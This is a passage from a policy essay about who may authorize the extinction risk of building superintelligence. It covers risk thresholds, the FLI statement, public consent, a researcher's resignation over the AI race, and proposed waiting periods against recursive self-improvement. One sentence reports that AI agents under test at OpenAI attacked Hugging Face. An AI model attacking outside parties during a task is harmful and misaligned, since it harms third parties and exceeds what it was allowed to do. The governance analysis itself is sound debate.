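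A company could easily produce such an estimate. Suppose a regulator requires the yearly chance that a model helps someone carry out a biological attack to be below one in 10,000. The company divides an attack into five steps: having the idea, acquiring the pathogen, growing it, preparing it for use and releasing it. If it gives each step a 10 percent chance, the total is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000, and the model passes. At 20 percent per step, the total is 0.2^5, or about one in 3,000, and the model fails. With so little data, nobody could prove that 10 percent was the wrong choice. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking a different outside expert to judge each step, which would make it harder for anyone to steer the total.

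One proposal is that, until risk estimates improve, companies should use limits on risk to inform their decisions but not to settle them. Companies would rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are easier to test, and use risk estimates to help set those thresholds.

Most of these objections are about how to measure a risk, and they don't show that developers should decide how much of it is acceptable. An aircraft maker knows more about its planes than any official does and calculates their failure rates itself, but the regulator sets the limit and checks the calculation. Koessler and colleagues note that governments hold intelligence about terrorists and about weak points in society, so an AI developer working alone also lacks some of the evidence. Leaving the limit to developers doesn't prevent gaming either, because a company that chooses both the limit and the estimate can adjust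 whichever suits it.

The worry about false precision is harder to answer, since a model could pass a strict numerical test and still be dangerous. But a regulator can refuse a model without using a number, just as Cambridge's council banned the most hazardous DNA experiments in 1977 without an estimate of how likely they were to cause an epidemic. Koessler and colleagues suggest that when an estimate exceeds a limit, the company might have to notify a regulator with the power to veto the decision. The regulator could also require a written argument, with evidence, that the model is safe, and refuse the model if the argument is unconvincing.

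Regulators would also need a way to find out what risk the public will accept. Ziosi and colleagues list how to tie acceptable risk to actual harms as an unsolved problem, and name the affected public among those who should help solve it. They also cite proposals for panels of different groups with a stake in the outcome. Such a panel could ask the public to weigh stated benefits against a stated chance of catastrophe, which no survey has yet done.

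### One regulator and eight billion people

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals cover the risk to individuals within one mile of a plant and to the population within 50 miles. Nearly all these people live in the US, whose government sets the goals. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit for AI may have to cover harm anywhere in the world, because companies offer their models globally. But a regulator in California or Brussels answers only to its own public.

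The mismatch matters less when the limit applies to each person's risk. If a model has a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing everyone, a woman in Sacramento and a man in Lagos face the same danger. A Californian regulator that capped each resident's risk at that level would therefore also protect the man in Lagos, though he had no vote in California.

A one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to roughly 8,000 expected deaths, only about 39 of them in California. If the state counted only its own residents, it would consider about half a percent of the harm but all of the jobs and tax revenue that AI companies bring to it. A government that is home to a frontier developer could therefore honestly conclude that a gamble is good for its citizens when it is bad for most people exposed to it.

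A rich country could also be too cautious on other people's behalf. Jones's model suggests that poor people might accept more risk than Americans in return for the same growth. If a rich country stopped a technology that could cure diseases, people elsewhere would lose the cures without having any say in the decision.

Governments agree on common safety guidance for aviation and shipping through international agencies. A similar body for AI could set a maximum risk for every country and let each adopt a stricter limit. Its members would have to agree on that maximum, and a government that hoped to win the AI race would have little reason to accept a low one. Without such an agreement, Europe could keep a dangerous model off its market, but Europeans would still depend on a foreign government to stop the developer from training it.

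## The superintelligence statement and the Coxon resignation

Lawmakers in Europe and California require developers to explain how much risk they accept, but have not decided whether anyone may build superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and it has "strong public buy-in". In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and argued that companies should not take this gamble on their own. The institute and Coxon both wanted to take the decision away from companies, but neither said exactly who should make it instead.

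### A ban with two conditions

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin 2026), the institute's own account of the launch, lists signatories who agree on little else. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser, both signed. Others include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, two evangelical leaders and Prince Harry. The AI Safety Newsletter calls them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

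This breadth makes it hard to dismiss the statement as the cause of one faction. But its 71,390 signatures represent fewer than one in 100,000 people worldwide, and the list doesn't show how many people read the text and disagreed.

The statement requires both scientific consensus, which would settle how large the risk is, and public buy-in, which would settle whether the people exposed accept it. Scientists and the public therefore each have a veto. Even if the public wanted cures badly enough to accept a 5 percent risk, the ban would remain while scientists disagreed. It would also remain if scientists all believed the technology safe but the public opposed lifting it.

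AI Impacts' surveys show that scientists are far from a consensus on the risk. Even if they agreed on it, they might still disagree about whether superintelligence could be built safely, because the statement doesn't define "safely". If every expert believed that superintelligence had a one-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone, Aaronson, whose limit is 2 percent, might call that safe enough, but Kent, who multiplies the odds by the number of people, would count 8 million expected deaths. Scientific expertise can't settle that disagreement, so the sensible reading of the statement is that scientists agree on the probability and the public judges whether it is low enough.

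The AI researcher Stuart Russell, who signed, says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", because it only requires adequate safety measures first. He is right that developers could in principle meet the conditions, but nobody has said which scientists count or how many must agree, so the prohibition could outlast the reasons for it.

### What would count as buy-in

The institute published a US poll with the statement. According to Hardin, 64 percent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the present, unregulated course. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because the 95 percent includes anyone who was unsure or wanted slightly more regulation. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's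 executive director, said that no developer had asked humanity for its view and that the institute had, but the institute had polled only Americans, who make up about 4 percent of humanity.

A better poll could fix both faults but would still be weak authorization. People answer a pollster in seconds, nobody has to act on the answer, and they can't take their permission back. A vote has the force a poll lacks, but voters rarely get to vote on this question alone. In the November 2026 midterm elections, many American communities voted on measures to restrict data centres, which house the computers AI runs on. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reports that 46 of 47 such measures passed, and that Senator Bernie Sanders called this "an unmistakable message".

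The message is less clear than he suggests. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, cites a different count, in which about 33 of roughly 45 restrictive measures on the ballot passed, and notes that voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. People who voted against a nearby data center may have no opinion on extinction.

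A citizens' assembly, whose members are ordinary people chosen by lot, would have time to learn about the question. The Cambridge review board worked in much this way, except that the city manager picked its members. An assembly of 1,000 people drawn by lot from the whole world would include about 40 Americans and 180 Indians, which is closer to a global electorate than any election gets. But the other eight billion people would never have chosen its members to decide for them. The assembly's verdict would be valuable evidence of what people would accept once they understood the question, but it wouldn't amount to their consent. The verdict would also depend on who wrote the assembly's briefing.

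Only a treaty could bind developers in several countries at once. Some of the governments signing it would not answer to their own citizens, and its terms would mostly reflect the wishes of the few states where the leading companies work. A treaty between the United States and China could halt most frontier development, which would make Nigerians safer without giving them any say.

### Objections to asking the public

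Most voters know little about AI, and some of what they read is wrong. A summary above The Korea Times' *Gambling with our lives* misattributes Hubinger's personal estimate of the extinction risk, more than 10 percent, to Anthropic. Voters who rely on such reports may accept or refuse a risk because they misjudge its size.

A voter can say whether she would accept a one-in-100 chance of death for a cure for cancer without knowing how to train a model, just as a patient can decide about surgery without being able to perform it. Experts can tell her the odds, but they have no special authority to decide whether those odds are good enough. This reply works only if somebody gives her odds she can trust, and for superintelligence the experts' estimates run from near zero to more than half. The objection then applies to the companies too, because their staff don't know the odds either.

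Another objection is that one country's ban could deprive people elsewhere of cures without giving them a say. But a country that permits the technology also decides for everyone, and if the result were extinction, nobody could undo it or opt out. A later Congress could lift a mistaken ban, and other countries would remain free to build in the meantime. That freedom means little to countries without the chips or the money, though, and lifting the ban wouldn't help patients who died while it was in force.

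There is also no global electorate, but that does not excuse developers from asking anyone. If it did, a factory that endangers one town would need the town's permission, while a company that endangers every town on Earth would need nobody's, because it had put too many people at risk to ask them. It is more sensible to treat authorization as a matter of degree. An act of Congress would represent 4 percent of the people exposed, a treaty among many democracies would represent far more, and a decision by a company's board would represent almost none.

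Asking takes time, and people die while they wait. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent of humanity. Even on the generous assumption that superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths from its first day, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. On Hubinger's estimate, that is about a twelfth of the risk.

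Public debate alone can't lower the risk. A year's delay lowers it only if researchers use the time to make the technology safer and no rival uses it to get ahead. However, supporters of the statement want developers to keep building narrower AI tools for medicine, so a delay would hold back only the cures that require superintelligence.

All these objections assume that a company may build superintelligence unless the public manages to stop it. Lazar (2024) argues in *Governing the Algorithmic City* that people who hold power over others must have the authority to use it. If this requirement applies to frontier developers, the first question is what authorizes them to build superintelligence at all.

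The usual answer, that people in a free society may do whatever the law does not forbid and that scientists need no licence to think, is a good rule for research that poses little or no danger to others. It is a poor one for an activity whose own practitioners give it a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. US federal law doesn't regulate AI models, according to The Korea Times, so a company can truthfully claim that it is breaking no rule. But lawmakers do not permit a danger just by failing to address it.

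A developer can answer better by pointing to President Trump, an elected leader who has supported rapid development while aware of the warnings. His support provides some authorization from Americans, although few of them voted on this issue, and it can't cover anyone abroad.

### The charge of gambling

Jacob Coxon, 27, had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast quantities of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

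Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives* quotes the post at length. Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes. He thought people at Anthropic had, but felt obliged to build the technology first because nobody else would do it responsibly. He called accepting this race a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack".

Part of his objection concerns the burden of proof. He wrote that trying to solve alignment in a hurry should require "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". Anthropic's argument for staying in the race compares a careful company in the lead with a careless one. Coxon wanted Anthropic to also consider an agreement to slow down. He thought such an agreement had become more likely since AI agents under test at OpenAI attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. He also thought preventing a global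 race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

His remark about Slack also raises the question of who has the authority to accept the risk, which would remain even if the odds were good. A few colleagues in a private chat can't accept a risk for people who don't know about the conversation.

According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still has equity in OpenAI. He had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead it to skip steps. He was not accusing the company of misconduct, so his objection would also apply to a scrupulously honest developer.

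The next day Hubinger wrote that Coxon was "correct" and gave his own estimate of the risk. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger also said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, added in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes him as saying that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

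Hubinger also called the risk from present models "low", but many people who repeated his figure left that out. If he is right, the danger comes from systems nobody has built yet, and there is still time to ask the public before anyone builds them. The statement's first condition is that scientists agree superintelligence will be built safely. They can hardly agree on that while Hubinger, who heads alignment science at a leading company, says the company has no plan for doing it.

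Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune's reporter complained that such warnings leave the public anxious and unsure what to do. Axios asked its readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-10 chance of ending in catastrophe. That week, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety.

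Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, was more sceptical and said the post spread partly because "fear sells". The number of views is weak evidence of what informed people would accept.

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport objected to the companies' conduct even though he doubts the extinction claim. These positions are consistent. If a host serves a drink that he believes has a one-in-ten chance of being poisoned, he has wronged his guest even if the drink was harmless. An executive who sincerely gives such odds of extinction is in a similar position, unless he can show that someone else would otherwise expose people to a greater risk.

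When Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, the investor Azeem Azhar said, according to SiliconANGLE, that an honest company would have to put the extinction risk in its prospectus. American securities law requires companies to tell investors about the risks before they buy, and an investor who dislikes them can choose not to buy. People who buy no shares face the same risk of extinction and cannot decline it.

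### Slowing down or stopping

Coxon's colleagues had already asked for outside help. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that, according to Nolan, called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. The Korea Times reports that Amodei also signed, and that the signatories asked Washington to support a coordinated slowdown. Developing such tools doesn't commit anyone to using them, which may help explain why both worried researchers and a chief executive signed.

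Amodei's September essay proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek agreement with China on safety while still restricting chip exports. He went further in November and outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that AI is not a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because developers' choices change the odds and could make the risks "very small".

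This partly answers the charge of gambling, since a driver who can brake isn't relying only on luck. But the passengers still can't control the brake, and Hubinger, who leads the research meant to make the risk small, doesn't think that research is clearly on track.

The main danger Amodei wants the law to prevent is full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model builds its successor without human involvement. Under his proposal, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this wait, with an exemption for safety work, and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

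Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", since American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 90-day wait halted all progress, two such waits would use up a six-month lead. The real loss would be smaller, because the company could keep working with its older models.

The blogger at Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough to end the delay. The blogger also notes that Anthropic had told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in October, before its shares began trading. This warning in the prospectus makes the delay more likely to be real, as the blogger concedes, but it doesn't give anyone outside the company a say in how long the delay lasts.

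Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, attacked the plan from the other side. According to Freedom Bunker, he complained that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. He also thinks that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from competition. Both dangers are real, but voters can remove a government that abuses its power and have no such control over a chief executive.

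On the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also called for limits. Phillips (2026), in *Call Me A Radical*, quotes them as wanting "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold. The quoted passage doesn't specify who would judge whether the safeguards were sufficient. If each company judged its own, the proposal would resemble the frameworks developers already write for themselves.

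In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also halt work on other advanced models until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and developers would then need federal approval to release such models. Some violations could carry 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

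The bill is stricter than the 2025 statement in that it contains no conditions for lifting the ban. Even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public wanted it, Congress would have to pass another law to allow it. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) notes that the bill also calls for international agreements to prevent the development of superintelligence abroad.

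Trump has resisted calls for more government oversight, which puts him at odds with Amodei, Altman and Musk. In September he and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei says it recommends that the whole industry take steps like his embedded evaluators. NDTV Profit reported at the time that the accord is voluntary and provides for internal controls and outside auditors. Signatories can still decide for themselves how much risk to accept.

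| Proposal | What it would stop | Who could let work go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 statement | All development of superintelligence | Scientists and the public, by unstated means |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence permanently, and other advanced models until rules exist | Congress for superintelligence, a federal department for other models |
| Amodei's proposed waiting period | Use of a new frontier model to build the next, for 60 to 90 days | The developer, unless an agency extends the wait |
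| Anthropic's own waiting period | The same use, for 14 days | Anthropic |
| White House accord | Nothing | Each company |

### When the builders say they should not decide alone

A developer who says companies should not decide alone has accepted much of the critics' conclusion. He can still believe the benefits justify the risk, but he can no longer treat that belief as sufficient permission to proceed.

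A trustee who discovers that he has a personal interest in an estate doesn't have to stop work at once. He reports the interest to the court and, until someone else takes over, pays the bills and keeps the roof in repair, but he doesn't sell the house. In the same way, a developer waiting for a legitimate decision could run its existing services and continue its safety research. It should avoid steps that would make the decision meaningless, such as letting a model build its own successors or publishing a very powerful model for anyone to download. Once people have copies, no court or parliament can recall them all. On 1 December, the day after the essays by Amodei and by Altman and Brockman, Jeff Bezos announced Ergo, a large new Amazon model that anyone may download and modify. Nobody has shown that Ergo is dangerous, but if it were, a later decision against releasing it would come too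 late.

Anthropic's waiting period fits the trustee's role fairly well, but Amodei's position on whether to develop AI at all fits it less well. He writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. If Anthropic ever stopped believing this, he adds, "we would stop". He is therefore inviting the public to decide how fast companies should go, while the decision whether to go at all still depends on what Anthropic believes.

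He could answer that he is entitled to his opinion and Congress is free to reject it. That is a fair reply if his company would accept a refusal. A developer could show that it would accept one by supporting a law that allowed a public body to refuse a model outright, and by promising not to move the work abroad if a model were refused. Amodei's proposal comes close to such a law, because an agency that could extend the waiting period without limit could in effect refuse a model.

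The hardest case is a refusal that binds only American companies. Amodei fears that an authoritarian state would then build superintelligence first. That is a reason to prefer a treaty to a national ban, and perhaps a reason for Congress to refuse a ban until there is a treaty. But whether to risk extinction to stay ahead of another country is a question of war and peace, which democracies don't usually leave to contractors. If the argument about China is sound, Amodei can make it to Congress, which can decide with access to intelligence reports that he may not have.

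Some builders would also profit from the rules they propose, as Le Pogam suspects, so their admission doesn't prove their good faith. It still matters, because a company that has said it isn't the proper judge of the risk can't consistently oppose an outside limit by claiming that the decision is its own to make. It has to object to each limit on other grounds, such as vagueness, unfairness or the likely response of rivals.

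Congress may soon hear such explanations. On 2 December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech, and Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that he will reintroduce his bill in the session that starts in January. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Trump could veto the bill, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.
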